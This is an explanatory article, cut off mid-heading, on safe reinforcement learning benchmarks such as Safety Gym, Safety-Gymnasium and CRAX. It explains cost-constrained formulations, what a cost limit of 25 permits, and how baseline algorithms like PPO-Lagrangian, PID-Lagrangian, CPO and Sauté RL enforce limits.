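# Safety-Gymnasium and the benchmark suites for safe reinforcement learning: what they measure and how dated they have become

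## Rewards, costs and limits: the problem the benchmarks pose

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. At each time step the agent observes its surroundings and takes an action, and the environment returns a number, the reward, which is higher the better the action served the task. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. Today it is usually a neural network that outputs probabilities for actions, so the same policy may respond differently to the same observation. Training adjusts the network so that actions that led to more reward become more probable. Each run of the task from reset to end is called an episode, and the aim is a high average total reward per episode.

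In safe reinforcement learning, the agent must also meet safety requirements, which in practice mostly means keeping a second number, the cost, below a limit. Researchers compare methods on a few shared suites of simulated tasks. The two best known are Safety Gym, from OpenAI (2019), and its successor Safety-Gymnasium, from Peking University (2023). In a typical task, a small robot drives to a series of goals across a floor with danger zones. It earns reward for getting closer to a goal and incurs a cost for every step inside a zone.

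An agent that learns by trial and error finds out that an action is harmful by taking it. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, who introduced Safety Gym in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), worried about robots that injure people and power-grid controllers that damage the grid. Even after training, an agent that has learned from reward alone will drive through a danger zone whenever that is the quickest route. In *CRAX*, a newer suite of the same kind, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) plotted single episodes of a goal-reaching task. PPO, a standard algorithm that ignores cost, drove straight through the zones and reached 33 goals, while an algorithm with a cost limit avoided most of the zones and reached 31. Over ten training runs of each algorithm, PPO's policies incurred a cost of about 100 per episode. The cost-limited policies incurred about 25 and earned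 roughly a tenth less reward.

### The constrained problem

The usual formal statement is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state, and a reward function. The constrained version, for which the field's standard reference is a 1999 book by Eitan Altman, adds one or more cost functions and a limit for each. With a single cost, and with $r_t$ and $c_t$ for the reward and cost at step $t$, the problem is to find the policy $\pi$ that solves

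$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c_t\Big] \le d .$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over all the episodes the policy might produce, $T$ is the last step and $d$ is the cost limit. A policy that meets the limit is feasible. Under this formula, every feasible policy ranks above every infeasible one, however much reward the infeasible one collects, and reducing a feasible policy's cost further does not improve its rank. Ray and colleagues defend ignoring these further reductions by arguing that most safety requirements have a point beyond which extra caution no longer makes a system usefully safer.

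Many papers write the same problem with discounting, which shrinks the weight of later steps by a factor $\gamma$ a little below 1:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le d .$$

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) defines the problem with discounted totals, as do Tomilin and colleagues. Both groups, however, report undiscounted totals per episode in their results tables, as Safety Gym does, and compare those with a limit of 25. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the value both groups use in their experiments, a cost of 1 at every step adds up to a discounted total of only about 100, so a limit of 25 on that total would let an agent be unsafe about a quarter of the time. On the undiscounted total of a 1,000-step episode, the same limit allows one unsafe step in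 forty. Tomilin and colleagues call their undiscounted totals estimates of the discounted ones, which can only be meant loosely. They also write the constraint so that it must hold from every starting state, which is stricter than the average over episodes that they measure. Anyone reading a benchmark score should have the first formula, the undiscounted one, in mind.

### What a limit of 25 permits

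By default, Safety Gym assigns a cost of 1 to each step with any unsafe contact and 0 to every other step. Every episode lasts 1,000 steps. Ray and colleagues set the limit at $d = 25$ for their experiments, and most later comparisons kept that value. A policy may therefore be unsafe in 2.5% of its steps and still meet the limit.

That easy translation into a percentage is a good argument for a cost of 0 or 1. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the average of such a signal is a frequency, so a designer can state the limit directly as a share of steps. With costs on an arbitrary scale, the designer first has to find out what a typical cost is. The paper mentions an earlier group that ran unconstrained PPO on its tasks to find this out before choosing its limits.

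The translation fails once the episode length or the cost function changes. CRAX applies the same limit of 25 to episodes of 200 to 2,000 steps, which allows 0.125 per step in the shortest task and 0.0125 in the longest. Some of its costs also grow with the size of the violation, such as how far a walking robot's body rises above a height limit. For these costs, a limit of 25 doesn't correspond to a fixed share of steps.

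Even in the simple case, the limit applies only to an average. A policy that incurs a cost of exactly 25 in every episode meets a limit of 25, and so does one that incurs 0 in 95% of episodes and 500 in the other 5%, since $0.05 \times 500 = 25$. Yet one episode in twenty under the second policy is unsafe for half its length. Limits on the chance of a bad episode, on the average of the worst episodes, or on any violation at all would separate the two. The second policy is also hard to detect by testing, because ten test episodes would all have zero cost about 60% of the time ($0.95^{10} \approx 0.6$).

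A mixture of this sort can be the best feasible policy. Suppose a robot comes to a fork where a short cut earns a reward of 10 at a cost of 50, and a detour earns 4 at no cost. If the average cost may not exceed 25, always taking the short cut is infeasible, and always taking the detour is feasible but earns only 4. Tossing a coin at the fork gives an average reward of 7 and an average cost of exactly 25. No feasible policy does better, even though half of the episodes under this one incur twice the limit. An ordinary Markov decision process always has an optimal policy without randomness, but Roy and colleagues note that this is no longer true once there are constraints.

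### Why the cost stays outside the reward

The obvious alternative is to drop the constraint and subtract a penalty from the reward, so that the agent maximizes the total of $r_t - w\,c_t$ for some weight $w$. Any ordinary algorithm can then train the agent. But the designer wants a particular level of safety and can't know before training which weight will produce it. Ray and colleagues made this their main argument for a separate cost, since too small a penalty produces an unsafe agent and too severe a penalty may produce one that learns nothing.

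Sometimes no weight is right. At the fork, the short cut is worth $10 - 50w$ and the detour 4, so the two tie at $w = 0.12$. With any smaller weight the agent always takes the short cut, at a cost of 50, and with any larger one it always takes the detour, at a cost of 0. At exactly 0.12, every mixture of the two scores the same, so the agent has no reason to prefer the one that meets the limit. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position* for constraints over fixed penalties across deep learning. They prove a similar result for a small textbook problem, minimizing $\cos x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$ while keeping $\sin x$ at or below some level $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1. The answer, $x = \arcsin \epsilon$, is inside the interval, but the minimum of $\cos x + w \sin x$ is at one end or the other whatever the weight.

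Many control tasks are easier than this. A robot can pass a little farther from a hazard, cost falls smoothly as the penalty weight rises, and some weight brings the cost to the limit. The designer still has to find that weight, and each attempt takes a full training run. Ramirez and colleagues cite an example from work on shrinking neural networks, in which reaching a target of 50% non-zero parameters took seven runs with a penalty, while a constrained method could do it in one.

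Roy and colleagues measured how the search for penalty weights grows with the number of requirements. Their agent had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off lava 99% of the time and not running out of energy 99% of the time. For each requirement they tried seven penalty weights, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward, and trained one agent for every combination.

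| Requirements | Training runs | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | All met the requirement, and many also did well on the task |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 met both requirements and did well on the task |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | None met all three and did well on the task |

A grid of seven values is coarse, and Roy and colleagues acknowledge that an expert or a cleverer search would do better. The most striking row also applies least to the benchmarks. Ray and colleagues combine every hazard in a Safety Gym task into one cost with one limit, so a penalty there needs only one weight.

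A single weight on cost doesn't carry over well from one task to another. Tomilin and colleagues tested a version of PPO that subtracts the cost from the reward with a weight of 1.0 on every task. On the three difficulty levels of their goal-reaching task, it ended with costs of 10, 50 and 88. With the same robot, that weight was unsafe at the second and third levels but too cautious at the first, where a method that adjusts its weight during training earned about a quarter more reward at a cost of 24.9. Across all tasks and levels, the fixed-weight version's final cost ranged from 0.4 to 418, and the share of tasks on which it stayed within the limit fell from 88% at the lowest level to 25% at the highest. They did not tune the weight for each task, so these results don't rule out that a good weight exists for every one. A cost limit is set in the units the designer cares about. When they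 changed the limit to 15 and to 35, the self-adjusting method's cost followed it on every task, and tightening the limit lost much more reward than loosening it gained.

One repair is to penalize only the part of the cost above the limit. *Position* exempts classical methods of this type from its criticism, but *CSPO* (2026), a paper on a newer safe-learning algorithm, describes a different difficulty with them. If the penalty is smooth, such as the square of the excess, it is almost flat just above the limit, so a small violation adds almost no penalty and the policy exceeds the limit to gain reward. The violation vanishes only as the penalty's weight goes to infinity, and very large weights make training noisy and can leave the policy overly cautious. Some penalties with a sharp corner at the limit work with a finite weight, under extra mathematical conditions, but how large that weight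 must be again depends on the problem.

A penalty is still appropriate in some cases, and Ramirez and colleagues recommend one when the quantity is a soft preference and some of it may be traded for performance. Using a separate cost does not solve the older problem that somebody has to write the cost function and may get it wrong. Ray and colleagues report the complaint that constraints are "simply moving the alignment problem around", where alignment means getting an agent to do what its user intends. They reply that agents could learn costs from human feedback, as they already learn rewards, and conjecture that a rule such as not striking a human would transfer between tasks better than a reward for assembling a particular product. That is plausible, but the standard tasks cannot test it because the simulator supplies an error-free cost.

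### Safety during training and afterwards

The constraint in the formula applies to a single policy, but a training run produces thousands, and the early ones have not yet learned to avoid hazards. A method can break the limit for most of the run and still finish well within it, and a table of final scores will not show the earlier violations. Safety Gym therefore also records a cost rate, the average cost per step over all of training.

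In CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues trained four constrained methods on a task in which a humanoid robot has to move forward without exceeding a speed limit. All four finished below the cost limit of 25, but three had exceeded it during training. One of these, P3O, exceeded it by more than 25 on average over the entire run and still ended at 19.3. The fourth method, FOCOPS, never exceeded the cost limit, but it had barely learned to move, with a final reward of 228 compared with about 1,600 to 2,400 for the other three.

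The usual algorithms cannot avoid some unsafe behaviour during training. Ray and colleagues observe that a method with neither a model of its environment nor a store of past experience must keep encountering unsafe events to learn about them. They trained their two simpler robots for 10 million steps each, so an agent that stayed exactly at the limit in every episode would have been unsafe for 250,000 steps by the end of training.

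How much that matters depends on where the agent learns. In a simulator a collision harms nobody and only the finished policy counts, whereas on a physical robot the collisions during training are real. Ray and colleagues expected training to move into the real world as tasks became too complex to simulate, and they based their case for safe exploration on that forecast. Seven years later, Tomilin and colleagues describe large-scale training on faster simulators, with transfer to physical robots in some cases.

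## The baseline algorithms and how each enforces a cost limit

Most of the baselines in the safety benchmarks modify two ordinary learning algorithms, Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO, 2015) and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO, 2017). Neither accounts for cost. Both are on-policy, which means they run the current policy for a batch of episodes, use that batch to improve the policy, then discard the batch and collect a new one.

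To improve the policy, these algorithms need an estimate of how good each action was. A second neural network, the critic, learns to predict the total reward that follows from each state. Comparing that prediction with what actually followed an action gives the action's advantage, $A(s,a)$, which is positive if action $a$ was better in state $s$ than the policy's average choice there. Training makes actions with positive advantages more probable. The policy has to change in small steps, because the advantages come from the old policy's experience and are unreliable for a policy that behaves very differently.

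TRPO limits the step explicitly. At update $k$ it solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi_k,\, a \sim \pi}\big[A^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_k) \le \delta .$$

The states come from episodes of the current policy $\pi_k$. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the new action probabilities are from the old ones, and $\delta$ is a small number such as 0.01. The policies that meet the condition make up the trust region. PPO gets a similar effect more cheaply. With $\rho$ for the new probability of an action divided by its old probability, PPO maximizes the average of

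$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A\big),$$

where "clip" cuts $\rho$ off at the two ends of the range. With the usual $\epsilon = 0.2$, making a good action more than 20% likelier than before adds nothing to the score, so the policy has no reason to move further on that batch.

The constrained algorithms use the same components and usually add a cost critic, which gives a cost advantage $A_c(s,a)$ for every action. They differ in how they trade off the reward advantage against the cost advantage.

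### Lagrangian methods

Ray and colleagues built PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian for the release of Safety Gym in 2019. Both apply a classical technique from constrained optimization, in which training itself adjusts the penalty weight on cost. Write $J_r(\pi)$ and $J_c(\pi)$ for a policy's average total reward and cost per episode. The constrained problem is then equivalent to

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big).$$

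If a policy exceeds the limit, the bracket is positive, and raising the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ makes the whole expression arbitrarily low, so that policy can't be the maximum. If the policy is under the limit, the minimum is at $\lambda = 0$, which leaves only the reward.

Solving the inner problem afresh for every candidate policy would be hopeless, so the algorithms alternate. They improve the policy a little using the current multiplier, measure its cost, and then move the multiplier:

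$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_c - d)\big).$$

Suppose the learning rate is $\eta = 0.01$, the limit is $d = 25$, the multiplier starts at 0, and three successive batches have average costs of 60, 40 and 10. The multiplier rises to $0.01 \times (60 - 25) = 0.35$ after the first batch and $0.35 + 0.01 \times (40 - 25) = 0.50$ after the second, then falls to $0.50 + 0.01 \times (10 - 25) = 0.35$ after the third.

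The multiplier rose at the second update although the cost had already fallen by a third. By the end, the cost is far below the limit, but the multiplier is the same as when the cost was 60. If the cost stayed at 10, the multiplier would take three more updates to return to zero, and until then the agent would give up reward to keep the cost lower than necessary. The falling multiplier also lets the cost climb again, and the multiplier is at its lowest when the cost next crosses the limit.

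This happens because the multiplier is a running total of past violations. It peaks when the cost falls back to the limit and bottoms out when the cost rises past it, so the multiplier lags the cost by a quarter of a cycle. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, plotted this pattern in training runs and found oscillation or slow-settling overshoot in most of the Safety Gym tasks. Each swing also takes many training steps. Ray and colleagues used batches of 30,000 steps for their simpler robots, so an algorithm that updates the multiplier once per batch makes about 333 updates in a run of 10 million steps. The three batches in the example would contain 3,300 unsafe steps.

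Stooke and colleagues point out that the known convergence proofs require the multiplier to change more slowly than the policy, which allows many violations before the penalty takes full effect. An acceptable average cost over training also does not guarantee that the final policy's cost is acceptable. At the fork described earlier, an adjustable multiplier rises when the agent takes the short cut and falls when it takes the detour. It can hover around the break-even weight of 0.12, with an average cost near 25 over many updates, while individual policies strongly favour one route.

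Results also depend on the settings. SafePO, the code library that Ji and colleagues released with Safety-Gymnasium, starts the multiplier at 0.001 and updates it using Adam, an optimizer that rescales its steps and gives them momentum, with a learning rate of 0.035. With Adam's default settings, the three costs above would take the multiplier to 0.036, 0.068 and 0.082, so it would still be rising at the third update, when the cost is well under the limit. The textbook formula therefore only approximates what the library runs.

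Reward Constrained Policy Optimization (RCPO; preprint 2018, conference paper 2019) uses the same multiplier but subtracts the weighted cost from the reward before training the critic, so a single critic predicts $r - \lambda c$. This requires one fewer network, but every change in the multiplier changes the critic's target and makes its existing predictions slightly wrong. Stooke and colleagues wanted a multiplier that could change quickly, so they used separate critics for reward and cost. In SafePO, RCPO runs on the natural policy gradient, a close relative of TRPO.

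### Damping the multiplier

Engineers know the running-total rule as integral control. A heater that responds only to the accumulated shortfall in temperature will overshoot in the same way as the multiplier. The standard remedy is a PID controller, which adds a proportional term for the present error and a derivative term for its rate of change. Stooke and colleagues applied it to the multiplier. With $\Delta_k = J_c^{(k)} - d$ for the excess cost at update $k$, their rule is

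$$I_k = \max(0,\, I_{k-1} + \Delta_k), \qquad \lambda_k = \max\Big(0,\; K_P \Delta_k + K_I I_k + K_D \max\big(0,\, J_c^{(k)} - J_c^{(k-1)}\big)\Big).$$

Setting $K_P$ and $K_D$ to zero gives back the ordinary method. The derivative term responds only to rising cost, so it resists an approach to the limit without slowing a retreat from it. For the same three costs, and with SafePO's values of $K_P = 0.1$, $K_I = 0.01$ and $K_D = 0.01$, the two rules give:

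| Update | Average cost | Ordinary multiplier | PID multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 0.35 | 4.45 |
| 2 | 40 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.35 | 0 |

The PID multiplier is high while the cost is high and drops as soon as the cost does. (In a real run, the costs would differ between the columns after the first update.) Such large jumps in the multiplier could wreck the policy, so Stooke and colleagues divide the combined objective by $1 + \lambda$. A multiplier of 4.45 then puts 82% of the weight on cost and 18% on reward, without making the step larger.

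The damping also has a mathematical explanation. John Platt and Alan Barr had shown in 1988 that the ordinary method, in continuous time, obeys the equation of a damped spring,

$$\ddot{x} + A\dot{x} + \alpha\, g(x)\nabla g(x) = 0,$$

where $x$ stands for the parameters, $g(x)$ is the excess over the limit and $\alpha$ is the multiplier's learning rate. The last term pulls the system back towards the limit, and the matrix $A$ determines how quickly the swings die out. Stooke and colleagues prove that a proportional term of strength $\beta$ changes $A$ to $A + \beta \nabla g \nabla g^{\top}$. The added matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so it can only help the damping.

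Ji and colleagues warn that a high learning rate for the ordinary multiplier causes excessive oscillation. When Stooke and colleagues swept the rate upward, the oscillations in cost shrank and finally disappeared, but the multiplier itself began to jump between extremes, and the agent earned less reward. Adding a proportional term at a moderate rate kept both the cost and the multiplier fairly steady.

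Stooke and colleagues also addressed the multiplier's dependence on the scale of the rewards. The multiplier converts cost into units of reward, so multiplying all rewards by ten makes the correct multiplier ten times larger, and the old settings then adjust it too slowly. They rescaled the cost gradient to the same length as the reward gradient, after which training curves were nearly identical for rewards multiplied by 0.1, 1 and 10.

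Studies disagree on whether the PID version helps. Ji and colleagues saw fewer badly unsafe episodes during training with it than with PPO-Lagrangian, at similar reward. *Saute RL* (2022), which introduced a rival method, reports no significant difference between PID-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian, even after much tuning. The results may differ partly because each group measured different things, since swings above and below the limit can cancel in an average. The evidence for PID is strongest for the narrower claim that it damps oscillation.

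### Trust-region and projection methods

A Lagrangian method finds out that its penalty was too small when the next batch comes back over the limit. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, wanted to rule out the violation before the update. Their algorithm, CPO, adds a condition on predicted cost to TRPO's problem:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi_k,\, a \sim \pi}\big[A^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi_k,\, a \sim \pi}\big[A_c^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big] \le d, \quad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_k) \le \delta .$$

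The left side of the cost condition is the current policy's cost plus the predicted change. Ray and colleagues say that CPO in effect computes a new penalty weight from scratch at every update. It therefore has no running total to cause slow oscillation. Ji and colleagues observed that CPO's cost stayed closer to the limit during training than PPO-Lagrangian's.

The prediction has several sources of error. It uses the states that the old policy visited, although a new policy will visit others. Achiam and colleagues prove a bound on the resulting violation:

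$$J_c(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_c}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\epsilon_c$ is the size of the new policy's average cost advantage in the state where it is largest. This is the formal basis for the paper's claim of near-satisfaction of the constraint at every update, but with ordinary settings it guarantees very little. For $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$, SafePO's values, the permitted excess is about $1{,}400\,\epsilon_c$. With costs of 0 or 1 the discounted total can't exceed 100 in any case, so the bound says something about a limit of 25 only if $\epsilon_c$ is below roughly 0.05. Achiam and colleagues also derive a stricter update, which penalizes distance from the old policy and would keep every policy within the limit if the initial one was. They set it aside because its steps become very small when $\gamma$ is close to 1.

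Solving the problem for a neural network introduces more error. *Fault Identification Enhancement with Reinforcement Learning (FIERL)* (2024), an application of CPO, describes the usual approach, which replaces the objective and the cost condition with linear approximations around the current policy, and the KL divergence with a quadratic one. The solution involves the inverse of a matrix with one row per network parameter, and CPO approximates that inverse iteratively. A line search then shortens the step if a check on the batch fails. The current cost is also an estimate, which SafePO bases on batches of 20,000 steps, or 20 full episodes of a navigation task. If the policy is far over the limit, the trust region may contain no policy that meets the cost condition. CPO then ignores reward for that update and only tries to reduce cost.

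Ray and colleagues found that CPO exceeded the limit on nearly all Safety Gym tasks, while the Lagrangian methods mostly kept to it. This was the reverse of the 2017 result, and they attributed it to the errors from CPO's approximations. However, they had left out a learned predictor of failures that altered the cost signal in the original, so they weren't testing the complete 2017 method. Joshua Achiam worked on CPO, Safety Gym and the PID method in turn. In his doctoral thesis, *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), he writes that the benchmark exposed CPO's limits and prompted the change of direction.

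Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2020), in *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization*, addressed the case in which CPO's problem has no solution. Their algorithm, PCPO, first takes TRPO's step for reward and ignores cost, then moves to the nearest policy that meets the predicted limit. If $u$ is the reward step, $a$ the gradient of cost and $b = J_c(\pi_k) - d$ the current excess, the new parameters are

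$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k + u - \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{a^{\top}u + b}{a^{\top}L^{-1}a}\right) L^{-1}a .$$

The numerator is the predicted excess over the limit after the reward step. If the policy is 5 over the limit and the reward step would add 4, the correction must remove 9. If the policy were 10 under the limit, the numerator would be $-6$ and PCPO would make no correction. The matrix $L$ determines whether "nearest" means the smallest change in the network's parameters or in its action probabilities.

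PCPO can always compute a correction, even when the policy is far over the limit, but it relies on the same linear approximation of cost as CPO. Its bound on violations also gets looser the further the policy is over the limit. Across four control tasks, Yang and colleagues reported an average of 3.5 times fewer violations and about 15% more reward than earlier methods. On Safety-Gymnasium, however, Ji and colleagues found that PCPO had both lower cost and lower reward than CPO.

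Two later algorithms avoid the large matrix and train by ordinary gradient descent. First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space (FOCOPS, 2020) begins by asking what the best update would be if the policy could be any function at all and not just one that the network can represent. That problem has a solution in closed form:

$$\pi^{*}(a \mid s) \;\propto\; \pi_k(a \mid s)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{A(s,a) - \nu A_c(s,a)}{\tau}\right).$$

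An action becomes more probable if its advantage exceeds $\nu$ times its cost advantage. With $\nu = 0.5$, an advantage of 1 and a cost advantage of 2 cancel out. The parameter $\tau$ controls how sharply the probabilities shift. FOCOPS then trains the network to imitate $\pi^{*}$, but the match is imperfect. It also adjusts $\nu$ after each batch by a rule like the Lagrangian one instead of solving for it exactly, so $\nu$ can lag behind the cost here too.

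Constrained Update Projection (CUP, 2022), which came partly from the Safety-Gymnasium group, has the same two stages as PCPO. It first improves reward, then searches for a policy that stays close to the improved one while reducing cost. Both stages use gradient descent on the original functions, so CUP does not need CPO's linear and quadratic approximations. It still estimates advantages from the old policy's states, and a multiplier again sets how heavily cost is weighted in the second stage.

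### Penalties, switching and safety budgets

Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization (P3O, 2022) returns to penalizing cost above the limit. It maximizes PPO's clipped reward objective minus $\kappa \max(0, \text{predicted excess cost})$. This penalty has a sharp corner at the limit, so a finite weight can be enough. Tomilin and colleagues describe P3O as raising $\kappa$ progressively while violations continue. Below the limit the penalty is zero and the policy is trained on reward alone, so when the true cost is close to the limit of 25, noise in a batch's cost estimate can switch the penalty on or off.

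Interior-point Policy Optimization (IPO, 2020) instead uses a logarithmic barrier, a penalty that grows without bound as the cost approaches the limit from below. Stooke and colleagues object that the barrier's strength needs tuning, that the method stops short of the best policy, and that it usually assumes a starting policy within the limit. A randomly initialized robot may not start within it.

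CRPO (2021) has no multiplier, so there is no penalty weight to tune or to build up during training. After each batch it compares the estimated cost with the limit. If the cost is within the limit, it takes a step to increase reward, and otherwise it takes a step to reduce cost. With batch costs of 60, 40 and 10, it would take two steps for cost and one for reward. While the policy is over the limit, CRPO ignores reward, however small the excess. Near the limit it can alternate between the two kinds of step, with each undoing the other's progress. Implementations can reduce this by adding a tolerance around the limit, but the tolerance then has to be chosen.

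All the methods so far limit only the average cost over episodes. Sauté RL, the method of *Saute RL*, applies the limit to each episode. It gives the agent one more observation, the remaining safety budget $z$. Without discounting, the rule is

$$z_0 = d, \qquad z_{t+1} = z_t - c_t, \qquad \tilde{r}_t = \begin{cases} r_t & \text{if } z_t \ge 0, \\ -n & \text{if } z_t < 0, \end{cases}$$

where $n$ is a large penalty and $\tilde{r}_t$ is the reward the agent receives. With a limit of 25 and costs of 0 or 1, the 26th unsafe step of an episode replaces every later reward with a penalty. Since the agent can observe its budget, it can learn to cut through a danger zone early on and keep clear of the zones once little is left. Any ordinary algorithm can train it, including PPO and TRPO.

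On a task in which a car drives to goals, *Saute RL* reports a mean safety cost of 0.22 during training and a cost of zero at the 99th percentile, compared with 13.72 and 83 for PID-Lagrangian. So Sauté RL removed most of the bad episodes, which the average-cost methods don't attempt. Some remained, because a mean of 0.22 with at least 99% of episodes at zero implies an average cost of 22 or more in the others. The paper's claim of "almost surely safe" behaviour applies to the optimal policy of the altered problem, which a trained network only approximates. Sauté RL may also give up reward that an average limit would allow, since a low-cost episode can't offset a high-cost one, so at the fork it would have to take the detour every time.

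### Reusing experience and learning a model

On-policy methods have particular difficulty with rare harms. As the policy becomes safer, its batches contain fewer unsafe steps. Because the method discards old batches, its cost critic gradually loses the unsafe examples it was trained on. Ray and colleagues therefore recommended methods that store experience or build a model from it.

SAC-Lagrangian (2019) stores it. Its parent, Soft Actor-Critic (SAC, 2018), is off-policy: it keeps hundreds of thousands of past steps in a replay buffer and trains on random samples from it. Each entry records a state $s$, an action $a$, the reward $r$, the cost $c$ and the next state $s'$. The critics estimate $Q(s,a)$, the total discounted reward from taking action $a$ now and following the current policy afterwards. The stored step supplies the reward and the next state, and the current policy supplies the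 next action $a'$, so it doesn't matter that an older policy chose $a$. The cost critic learns in the same way, from the target

$$y_c = c + \gamma\, Q_c(s', a').$$

If the robot entered a danger zone and the critic expects a further cost of 3 from the next state, the target is $1 + 0.99 \times 3 = 3.97$. Training then adjusts the policy to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min(Q_1, Q_2) - \lambda\, Q_c - \alpha \log \pi(a \mid s)\big].$$

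SAC uses the lower of two reward critics' estimates, $Q_1$ and $Q_2$, because a policy trained against a single critic tends to favor actions whose value that critic overestimates. The $\alpha$ term rewards some randomness in the agent's actions so that it keeps exploring. The multiplier $\lambda$ is updated as in PPO-Lagrangian, but its cost estimate should come from recent episodes, since the buffer contains many steps from earlier policies.

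With a typical sample of 256 steps per update and one update per step in the environment, each stored step is used for training 256 times on average before it leaves the buffer. PPO in SafePO makes up to 40 passes over a batch and then discards it. An off-policy agent can therefore learn from a single collision for much longer, and an agent that needs fewer steps in total has fewer chances to do harm during training. This reduction in harm isn't guaranteed, because SAC-Lagrangian still has to encounter each kind of hazard before it can learn from it, and its multiplier can oscillate like any other. The policy will also drift towards actions whose cost the critic underestimates, and taking the lower of two estimates, the remedy used for reward, would make this worse.

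Model-based methods use stored steps to train a network, often called a world model, that predicts the next state, reward and cost from a state and an action. The agent can then try out actions inside the model, where a collision harms nobody. The constrained cross-entropy method (2018) samples many candidate behaviours. If enough of them meet the cost limit, it keeps those with the highest reward; otherwise, it keeps those with the lowest cost. It then samples again near the ones it kept. A model-based version of PPO-Lagrangian (2022) instead trains a policy on episodes generated by the world model.

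The model may mispredict unsafe events because they are rare in the data, and an agent that optimizes against the model will favour any route on which the model wrongly predicts no cost. Conservative and Adaptive Penalty (CAP, 2022) adds a margin to the predicted cost wherever the model is uncertain, and adjusts that margin according to the costs the agent actually incurs. SafeDreamer (2023), partly by members of the Safety-Gymnasium group, is also model-based.

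### What SafePO and OmniSafe contain

Most papers take these baselines from one of two libraries by the Peking University group. Ji and colleagues count 16 safe-learning algorithms in SafePO, but six of them ignore cost: the plain policy gradient, the natural policy gradient, TRPO, PPO, and the cooperative multi-agent algorithms MAPPO and HAPPO. Eight are constrained single-agent algorithms, and the remaining two, MAPPO-Lagrangian and MACPO, are multi-agent counterparts of PPO-Lagrangian and CPO. SafePO has no off-policy or model-based methods.

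OmniSafe covers a broader range of algorithms. As of September 2025, its documentation lists Lagrangian and PID versions of three off-policy learners (SAC, DDPG and TD3), five model-based methods, and several methods that learn only from recorded data. It marks others as not yet implemented, including LA-MBDA, a 2022 method with a learned world model. The newest algorithms it marks as implemented date from 2022, and its list of "latest" papers ends in early 2023. Newer benchmarks use the same pool of algorithms. Of the seven safe-learning methods that Tomilin and colleagues reimplemented for CRAX in 2026, six date from 2019 to 2022, and the seventh is PPO with a fixed penalty.

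The years below are those of conference publication, where there was one.

| Algorithm | Year | How it enforces the limit | Library |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 2017 | Predicts cost inside a trust region and excludes policies over the limit | SafePO, OmniSafe |
| Constrained cross-entropy method | 2018 | Samples behaviours and keeps the best that meet the limit | OmniSafe |
| PPO-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian | 2019 | Adjustable multiplier on cost | SafePO, OmniSafe |
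| RCPO | 2019 | Adjustable multiplier, with cost subtracted from reward | SafePO, OmniSafe |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 2019 | Adjustable multiplier, trained on stored data | OmniSafe |
| PID-Lagrangian | 2020 | Multiplier under a PID controller | SafePO, OmniSafe |
| PCPO | 2020 | Reward step, then projection back to the limit | SafePO, OmniSafe |
| FOCOPS | 2020 | Closed-form best update, which the network imitates | SafePO, OmniSafe |
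| IPO | 2020 | Logarithmic barrier below the limit | OmniSafe |
| CRPO | 2021 | Switches between reward steps and cost steps | OmniSafe |
| CUP | 2022 | Reward step, then projection by gradient descent | SafePO; OmniSafe names it among recent papers |
| P3O | 2022 | Penalty on predicted cost above the limit | OmniSafe |
| Sauté RL | 2022 | Safety budget as an extra observation | OmniSafe |
| CAP | 2022 | Learned model with a margin on uncertain costs | OmniSafe |

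## Safety Gym (2019)

By 2019 several groups had published safe-learning algorithms, but they tested them on different tasks and by different measures. Some plotted cost during training and preferred the method with fewer or smaller spikes, while others counted how often an agent entered an unsafe state. AI Safety Gridworlds, an earlier suite from DeepMind, had only one environment for safe exploration. Ray and colleagues expected more agents to train in the real world and wanted the field to share a common problem and set of tasks. OpenAI released their suite, Safety Gym, on 21 November 2019.

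In its release announcement, *Safety Gym* (2019), OpenAI predicted that developers would one day measure a system's safety much as they already measured its accuracy, and suggested that governments could use such measurements for safety standards.

Safety Gym consists of a fixed suite of 27 tasks and a builder for assembling new ones from ready-made robots, objects and safety rules. Both run on MuJoCo, a physics simulator.

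### Robots, tasks and unsafe objects

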